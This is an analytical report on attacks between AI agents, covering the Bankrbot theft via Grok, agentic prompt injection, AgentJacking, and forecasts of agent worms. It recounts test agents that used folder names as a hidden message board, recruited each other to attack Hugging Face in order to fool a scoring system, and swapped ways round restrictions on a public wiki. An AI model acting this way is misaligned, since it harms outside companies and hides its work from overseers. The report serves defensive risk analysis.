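According to 0xDeployer, an earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr's developers left that block out when they rewrote the software. They have since added a stronger one, and account owners can also stop Bankrbot from acting on any replies.

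Blocking Grok protects only Grok's wallet. Any other account that posts a model's answers automatically could have the same problem, and its operator may not know that Bankr has created a wallet for it. A cap on payment size, or a list of approved recipients, would still protect a wallet if Bankrbot misjudged who was giving the order. CryptoSlate notes that Bankr's documentation already described approved-recipient lists.

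A person, not an autonomous agent, chose the victim, wrote the message and received the tokens. The case therefore counts as an agent-to-agent attack under the broad definition but not under the narrow one. The success rate of such attacks is unknown because nobody has reported how many similar attempts failed.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July, the attackers were agents that chose their own steps, but they attacked a company's servers rather than other agents. The most detailed outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

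OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents a test of their ability to exploit software flaws. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents that received one began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but they shared a service for downloading software. Some discovered they could leave each other messages in the names of folders on that service.

About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July, posting more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring system. OpenAI wasn't actually running the check they were trying to evade.

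Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that, besides Hugging Face, the agents got into the systems of a customer of the cloud computing company Modal Labs and a user's account at another service. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents with an improvised message board, but decided the test didn't need to stop.

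#### How agents drew others in

The attack spread through the board on 11 July, after one agent found a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers and another confirmed that it worked. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents that had already been active on the board for at least four hours soon took part.

Some agents gave others assignments. One sent hundreds, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that originated with it. Other agents tried to recruit volunteers for experiments that would probably make the volunteer fail its own task. When one volunteer hesitated, a recruiter urged it to keep its promise, saying the results would help hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues think the volunteer went ahead, though they didn't confirm this.

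Wijk and colleagues had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. An agent could have several motives, and 97 wanted information about the scoring system or access to it. Only 25 cited an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 wanted to help other agents. Most therefore seem to have had their own reason to join, though they got the idea and the means from the board.

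Few agents resisted. One concluded that the activity was malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, and the agent that had proposed it dropped the plan. Many others recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway. Wijk and colleagues found no agent that tried to alert a human.

#### Influence without an attack on agents

This case is better evidence of influence between agents than of attacks on them. The attack's target was Hugging Face, and the recruiters weren't trying to turn loyal agents against OpenAI, the company the agents worked for. Most of the agents had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, and the messages openly described what they were being asked to do. The recruitment could still be considered an agent-to-agent attack, because messages from some agents led others to do things OpenAI didn't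 want.

That influence still matters to anyone who defends agents, because an attacker who could write to such a board wouldn't need to hide an instruction. The readers already accepted work from strangers. Some of the agents recognized this risk, and several began signing their messages cryptographically after one accidentally posted under another's name and set off an unwanted action. At least 19 published keys for this purpose, but at least one agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

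The agents may have cooperated partly because of their training. OpenAI says most of its agents are meant to stay isolated, but in some runs they can delegate work to each other. A researcher told Wijk and colleagues that this kind of training might explain why agents accepted assignments, but their investigation did not cover the question. OpenAI lists "agents adopting goals from one another" among four causes of the incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI*.

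OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that unplanned communication had begun earlier, in May. Some of it took place outside the company's own systems. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters investigation, describes more than 15,000 edits by OpenAI's agents on a German wiki for programmers. The agents exchanged ways to cheat and get around restrictions. When an administrator began to delete the pages in alphabetical order, one agent told the others to look for a backup page whose name began with ZZZ. The wiki was public, so other companies' agents could use it too, but the article doesn't report that any of them followed the advice.

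The investigation of the July attack has important limits. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. They had about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them extremely long, and relied on AI systems to read them. They mainly used GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also taken part in the attack, and found that it sometimes missed important data and described the agents' behaviour too charitably. The messages themselves support the overall scale of the cooperation well, but the more detailed claims about motives are less certain.

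### Reports from the autumn of 2026

No public report yet appears to confirm that an agent worm has spread from one victim to another outside a test. Several reports from September and October sound similar but describe something else.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding weaknesses, had produced prompt injections that copied themselves. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports that agents put the hostile text into their emails and files, where other agents could read it. This happened in simulation, and OpenAI saw no effect outside it. The result is closest to Morris II and the other laboratory worms. It adds evidence that automated attackers can find such text, but not that anyone has used it in a real attack.

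Anthropic studied a different kind of worm, in which an AI model copies itself to new devices. In one experiment, the model GLM-5.2 spread another model to all eight devices on a network in four out of five attempts, after researchers removed some of the protections. Anthropic says that fully autonomous, self-replicating AI doesn't yet exist, according to the Bulgarian news article *AI може да се научи да се разпространява без човешка намеса* (24 Chasa). Such a program would break into machines without needing to persuade another agent to do anything.

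In October, the security company Forever Security reported finding a file of hostile instructions in the downloads folder of a customer's computer. According to TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware*, the file had a name that coding agents look for when they need project instructions. It was disguised as engineering notes and contained orders to install malware and steal login tokens.

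Forever Security says it stopped the original attack before it did significant damage, and later reproduced it with Codex and Claude Code. The company couldn't establish how the file had arrived, but assumes that a compromised website caused the browser to download it. It is unclear from the coverage whether the customer's own agent had begun to follow the instructions. If the file did come from a website, no second agent was involved. Nothing in the report suggests that the customer's agent passed the instructions on.

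## What the gap implies for near-term risk

In tests, researchers have made agents infect each other, smear each other and reveal their owners' secrets. Outside tests, the public record contains one well-documented theft in which hostile text passed through one deployed agent to another, and no confirmed outbreak of a self-spreading attack. This gap may exist because the losses are still to come, because attackers have easier ways to make money, or because victims don't notice or report attacks. All three explanations can be partly true, but they lead to different expectations for the next year.

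### The losses may be on their way

Many agents hold passwords or can spend money, and they read strangers' text on forums and in shared repositories. Researchers have already published working methods for attacking such agents, so criminals may only need time to adapt those methods and learn which are profitable.

Dave Gerry, the chief executive of Bugcrowd, predicts in Axios' *Your agents can be hacked by other agents* that attacks on agents will become "the No. 1 attack vector". He expects most of them to hit companies, because companies run most agents and give them access to nearly everything valuable. In February, Somalkar and Regalado of Straiker made the stronger claim that attackers were already widely exploiting the route from agent to agent, though they documented only one operator. Both companies sell security services, so they would profit if customers believed them. Axios adds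 that many recent cases involved agents acting in ways nobody intended, rather than hacking each other to break into an organisation.

Google makes an economic argument for the same expectation in a post from April 2026. In symbols, an attack is worth trying if

s × v > c

where s is the chance of success, v is what a success earns and c is the cost of an attempt. Google's researchers write that people used to regard prompt injection as exotic and difficult, and that even a compromised AI system often couldn't carry out malicious actions reliably. More capable agents raise both s and v, and attackers who automate their own work with agents lower c.

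The best evidence that companies' agents are already exposed comes from AgentJacking, a test described in Kaspersky's *Practical attacks on corporate AI agents* (2026). Many companies use a service called Sentry to collect error reports from their websites and apps. Sentry accepts reports from anyone, because errors often happen to visitors who haven't logged in. The researchers submitted false reports with an instruction to run a diagnostic package, and agents investigating the errors ran it. The package only contacted the researchers' server, and it did so from more than a hundred companies. A criminal could have sent the same reports with a package that stole passwords. Sentry blocked the researchers' version of the attack but didn't fix the underlying problem.

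### Attackers may have easier targets

Even if attacking agents is profitable, criminals may earn more for the same effort from phishing emails or badly configured servers. The incidents of 2026 fit this explanation well. ClawHavoc's operators uploaded hundreds of skills to a repository for agents, and most of those skills tricked the agents' owners into running ordinary malware. The hackerbot-claw account stole tokens through carelessly written build scripts, while Claude refused all four of the account's prompt injection attempts.

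Attackers who are already on a victim's computer may not gain much from using the AI agent there either. In August 2025, attackers published altered versions of Nx, a popular set of programming tools. Their malware looked for Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Amazon Q CLI, started them with approval prompts switched off, and instructed them to search for passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The campaign exposed thousands of secrets from hundreds of organisations. However, Kaspersky reported that the agents sometimes refused, unlike an ordinary search program, and that the attackers had to rewrite the malware so that it waited for the agents to finish.

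Models are also getting harder to fool with crude prompt injections. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the models behind automated attacks, notes that developers increasingly train models, and build the software around them, to resist such attacks. For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026), Nakibly and Babo collected 43 real injections that people had hidden in GitHub issues and proposed changes, and replayed each one against five recent models with simulated tools. Four of the models obeyed none of them, and GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, obeyed eight (19 per cent).

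Zero successes in 43 attempts is stronger evidence than hackerbot-claw's zero in four, but it is compatible with a true success rate of nearly 7 per cent. Eleven of the attacks were copies of the same bait, and counting them once raises that figure to about 9 per cent. Each model gave only one response per attack, so the test doesn't cover attacks that continue over several messages. Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are the natural choice for agents that have to read every new issue. The agents exposed to the most hostile text may therefore be the easiest to fool.

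### Victims may not notice

An attacker who misuses a company's own agent leaves few of the traces that security software looks for. Such software raises an alarm when an unfamiliar program searches for documents or opens stored passwords, but Kaspersky points out that a coding agent may do these things as part of its normal work, with its owner's permission. The attacker can also word the instructions to the agent in thousands of ways, so checking for known phrases won't catch them.

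Someone who notices a theft may still not find out how it began. Tran mentions prompt injections that agents store and act on later, which makes cause and effect hard to connect. If the instruction came from another company's agent, the victim's log shows the message but not what the other agent read before writing it. Axios reports that the most advanced models also reveal less of their reasoning than earlier ones did, which makes attacks harder for security teams to trace.

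Companies rarely have to disclose these attacks to the public. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that existing incident databases depend on news articles and voluntary reports. Under the EU AI Act, companies whose AI systems pose a systemic risk must report serious incidents to the authorities, but that duty doesn't extend to a shop whose AI purchasing agent has paid a fraudster.

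### What scans of the web and GitHub found

Counts of attempted attacks help separate these explanations. If attackers mostly prefer other methods, hostile text aimed at agents should be rare and amateurish. If the losses are only delayed, it should be becoming more common and more sophisticated. If the main problem is that victims don't notice attacks, skilled attempts should already be common, because the text exists even when nobody sees its effects.

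Google searched Common Crawl, a public archive that takes monthly snapshots of two to three billion web pages, for phrases typical of prompt injection. The researchers used a Gemini model to assess the context, then checked the results by hand. They found pranks, advice for AI summarisers, search-engine promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away, along with a small number of attempts to steal data and some commands to delete files. The theft attempts and deletion commands were crude, and many looked like experiments by individual website owners. Attackers didn't yet seem to be making large-scale use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

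The malicious category grew by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. At that pace it would triple in a year (1.32⁴ ≈ 3.0). But Google gives no absolute numbers, so the count could have risen from 100 pages to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. Common Crawl also leaves out most social media.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) examined 1.2 billion web addresses, nearly all from the October 2025 archive, and confirmed 15,387 injections. Only 13 were attempts to extract data, and another 157 contained destructive commands or similar. Website owners had written most of the injections themselves, often to protect their content or detect bots. In 5,200 tests, 13 models summarised pages that contained injections. The smaller models followed the injected instructions in up to 8 per cent of cases when they received a page as plain text. When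 the page kept its structure, the rate was between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

Nakibly and Babo found 43 attacks among 142.7 million GitHub issues, proposed changes and comments, or about one in 3.3 million. The number showed no clear trend over time. Some attackers had prepared carefully, however. In 24 cases they targeted an agent that the project ran, and in nine they used the names of that agent's tools or output fields, which they must have looked up. Nineteen of the attacks tried to steal secrets. Six sent data to services that security researchers often use for tests, so some of the attackers may not have been criminals. The search covered only text hidden from human readers, so the count excludes attacks in plain sight.

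Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes two campaigns that the security company Zscaler found. The attackers manipulated search engines to make agents more likely to find their pages, one of which posed as software documentation to run a payment scam. Unit 42 has also found injected instructions on live websites, including some meant to get past AI systems that review advertisements.

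The counts best fit the explanation from incentives, because serious attempts are rare and most others are crude. Google's 32 per cent rise and the well-prepared attacks on GitHub suggest that a few attackers are learning, as we would expect if losses are coming. The scans cannot measure how many attacks victims miss in private channels, because emails and messages between two companies' agents never appear in a public archive.

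Moltbook shows the risk of relying on the low attack rates found elsewhere. 10a Labs rated about one in 68 Moltbook posts as malicious, nearly 50,000 times the rate of attacks on GitHub. The two studies used different definitions, but that can hardly explain the whole difference. Hostile posts appeared within days of Moltbook's launch, so a new platform for agents could quickly attract many attacks even while the rest of the web has few.

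### How incidents reach the databases

In its July review, Kaspersky wrote that confirmed compromises through instructions on web pages "remain scarce". The review also covers Nx, AgentJacking and a scenario from Microsoft in which a company's finance agent gives data about unpaid invoices to a dishonest outside service. Kaspersky couldn't tell whether that scenario had happened. None of the review's examples involves one AI agent attacking another. Kaspersky's statement that confirmed compromises are scarce is more credible because the company sells security software and would benefit from a more alarming conclusion.

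Databases of AI incidents cover more cases, but they reflect what people choose to publish. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, sorted 487 public records about agents by how each case had become known:

| How the case became known | Records | Records with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
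| Disclosure of a vulnerability | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Disclosures and demonstrations outnumber attacks in the wild by 285 to 110, partly because researchers announce their successes and criminals usually don't. One research website supplied 75 of the 336 records in which a generative AI agent acted, and none of the 75 involved real harm. The high share of harmful cases among attacks in the wild is also misleading, because attacks that fail or go unnoticed are seldom recorded. Kumar and colleagues, whose employer sells security products for agents, warn against treating any of these counts as failure rates.

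Databases also count cases differently. Kumar and colleagues give a whole campaign one record, so ClawHavoc would count as much as a single stolen wallet. According to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the AI Incident Database separates incidents, which involve alleged harm or near-harm, from issues, where harm is only possible. By March 2026 it had 5,499 reports about 1,366 incidents, so counting reports would give a total about four times as high. There is no agreed rule on whether a repeated failure is one incident or many, according to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026).

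A case must pass six steps to enter a database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). Somebody must detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, keep a record and report it. The database must then pick up the report and judge that it is in scope. If 60 per cent of cases passed each step, only 0.6⁶, or 4.7 per cent, would reach the database. Dramatic harm to vocal, English-speaking victims passes most easily. A purchase that was slightly worse than it should have been might never be detected.

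The share of incidents that are reported probably also changes over time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, suggests that journalists may lose interest in individual incidents as AI becomes routine. Growing public attention to AI increases the number of reports, but the paper suggests that underreporting probably has the larger effect.

### What silence can rule out

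Suppose that N agent worms have spread outside tests, and that each had the same independent chance d of becoming public. The chance that none of them did is

(1 − d)ᴺ ≈ e^(−dN)

This falls to 5 per cent when dN is about 3. If there are no public reports, one can therefore be 95 per cent confident that N is no higher than about

3 / d

If d is 5 per cent, close to the result of the six-step example, the limit is 60 outbreaks. It is 15 if d is 20 per cent and 300 if d is 1 per cent. Nobody has measured d for attacks on agents. These figures are only upper limits, and a lack of reports is even more likely if there have been no outbreaks.

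Large outbreaks are harder to miss. If each victim has a 1 per cent chance of causing a public report, an outbreak with 18 victims becomes public about 17 per cent of the time, and one with 300 victims about 95 per cent of the time. The lack of reports would then be compatible with up to about 18 small outbreaks but no more than one large one. This assumes victims notice independently. If they all ran the same software and it kept no useful logs, they might all miss the worm.

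### What limited reach does to R

Whether a small outbreak can become a large one depends on the reproduction number, R = k × p. In their projection for AgentWorm, which assumed frequent contact and little cleaning, Zhang and colleagues calculated an R between 21 and 32, depending on the victim's model. An infected post on Moltbook would probably reach far fewer agents. A rough estimate is possible under these assumptions:

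- 1,000 agents visit regularly, about the number of addresses that Zenity Labs recorded.
- Each visits six times a day, which matches the four-hour schedule that *From Agent-Only Social Networks to Autonomous Scientific Research* (2026) also describes.
- Each reads 25 new posts per visit, the number in Moltbook's sample request.
- The site receives 32,800 new posts a day, the average in Zerhoudi and colleagues' sample.
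- A captured agent publishes one infected post before its owner or Moltbook stops it.
- That post gets an average number of readers, and none of them has caught the worm already.

Together the agents read 1,000 × 6 × 25 = 150,000 posts a day, so the average post has k = 150,000 / 32,800 ≈ 4.6 readers. With AgentWorm's average success rate of 63 per cent, R is about 2.9, roughly a tenth of the value in the projection but still enough for an outbreak to grow.

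However, the 63 per cent figure is too high for a forum, because an attacker there can't count on retries or long conversations. The table shows R for lower values of p, and also for a captured agent that posts on all six of its daily visits.

| Source of p | p | R with one post | R with six posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentWorm, with retries | 0.63 | 2.9 | 17 |
| AgentWorm, first attempt only | 0.46 | 2.1 | 13 |
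| Web pages, highest rate for plain text | 0.08 | 0.4 | 2.2 |
| Web pages, highest rate with structure kept | 0.011 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

With one post per captured agent, the outbreak can grow only if more than about 22 per cent of readers catch the worm and pass it on. With six posts, a little under 4 per cent is enough. The rates for web pages come from Khodayari and colleagues, in whose tests models only had to follow an instruction while summarising a page. A worm also has to persist and spread, so its rate should be lower. But a worm's author would probably refine its text more than the typical website owner does, which could raise the rate.

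The number of regular visitors is the weakest assumption. Zenity Labs regarded its count as a lower bound, and if there were ten times as many readers for the same number of posts, every R in the table would be ten times as high. The average also hides the effect of popular posts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites older work on computer viruses, which found that the outbreak threshold falls towards zero in networks where a few members have most of the connections. A worm that captured an agent with a post at the top of Moltbook could reach nearly every visitor.

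A worm on Moltbook would therefore probably die out if agents there resist as well as the models in the web tests did, but it probably would not if they are as compliant as AgentWorm's victims. Measuring p on a live forum would narrow the range more than further laboratory trials would, because existing trials already show that the mechanism works.

### Theft from single agents

More thefts from agents are almost certain over the next year, since attackers have already used agents to search victims' computers for secrets. Most will probably resemble the Nx attack, in which malware instructed an agent and no second agent was involved. There is too little evidence to estimate how many agents will lose money or keys, or what share of the thefts will be carried out through another agent.

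The damage depends mainly on what the agent can reach. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*, a researcher at the security company Forcepoint says a browser assistant is low-risk if it can only summarise pages. Shared wallets would increase the risk, because one successful injection could cost an owner the money that several agents use. Wider use of modes that skip human approval, or of small models to read strangers' text, would also increase it.

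Published forecasts predict that this risk will grow, but they are vague. Google expects attacks on the web to grow in scale and sophistication in the near future, and Gerry expects attacks on agents to become the most common kind. Neither gives a number or a date, so it will be hard to judge later whether they were right.

### Fraud through skills

Fraud through skills is also likely to continue, mostly with small losses for each victim. ClawHub's screening has kept the share of known malicious skills low (206 of 67,453 in May 2026), but scams such as money-radar got through because their instructions looked like ordinary business.

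Automatic installation would raise this risk most. Today an owner usually chooses a skill and has at least a chance to notice something odd. If an agent installed 20 skills at random from the May collection without asking, the chance that at least one was malicious would be

1 − (1 − 206/67,453)²⁰ ≈ 6%

Agents wouldn't choose skills at random, and some of the 206 skills were banned for reasons other than harming the person who installs them. But an agent that relies on download counts would favour skills whose counts an attacker has inflated. Operators like the one behind bob-p2p would also have more reason to advertise directly to agents.

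Kaspersky expects more attacks in which a provider changes a tool's description after a company has approved the tool, much as the publisher of money-radar could change its list of products. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard, and read each tool's description to learn how to use it. Kaspersky recommends that companies check every update before they allow it.

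### Relay between linked services

The theft from Grok's wallet is the only confirmed loss of this kind in about a year of public evidence. If such cases become public independently and at a constant rate of one a year, the chance of at least one more in the next year is 1 − e⁻¹, or 63 per cent. But a rate estimated from a single case is very uncertain. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from one public case in 40 years to between five and six a year.

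The number of links an attacker could exploit is growing. Nakibly and Babo found that many software projects use hidden notes in GitHub issues and comments to instruct and coordinate their own AI agents. In one project, an agent claims a task by posting a note, then rereads the thread eight seconds later to see whether another agent claimed it first. Between June and September 2026, notes for projects' own agents rose from 1.9 to 10.1 per million new issues and proposed changes.

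Anyone who can comment on a project can write a note in the format its agents use. In ten projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes that an attacker would have good reason to forge, because they recorded an approval, a change ready to merge or a skipped check. They didn't test whether the software that reads the notes verifies who wrote them, and they found no attack that copied a project's real format. If forged notes work, an outsider could instruct a powerful agent by imitating another agent it works with. Projects can prevent this by accepting such notes only from their own accounts.

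Shared wallets are also a danger, as are wallets that a service creates without the account owner's knowledge. Nakibly and Babo think the outcome depends on whether projects secure these channels before attackers learn to use them, but don't predict which will happen first.

### Self-sustaining spread

A large, self-sustaining outbreak on a public forum looks unlikely in the next year, though the range of possible values for R is too wide to justify a precise probability. An outbreak is more plausible among agents that run the same software and share several busy group chats, because AgentWorm succeeded in similar conditions. Small outbreaks that died out could already have happened without being reported.

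The risk is higher when agents run the same software, because an attack text that works on one will probably work on the next. Automatic installation of skills would also help a worm. Skills were AgentWorm's most successful route, but the researchers had to put the skill packages in place themselves. Turning on a sandbox by default would reduce the risk, because sandboxing stopped AgentWorm at every stage.

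The projection by Zhang and colleagues is the closest thing to a numerical forecast, but it doesn't estimate when an outbreak would happen or how likely one would be. A single fix is also unlikely to end the risk. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* argues that no patch can remove the weakness, because a worm exploits the same ability to follow instructions that makes agents useful. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, similarly writes that developers can't solve prompt injection once and for all.

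Harm can also spread among trading agents without a worm. If one agent's sales push down a price, others may sell in response and push it down further, even though nobody has given any of them a hostile instruction. Defences that find and isolate captured agents wouldn't stop this, because none of the agents has been captured.
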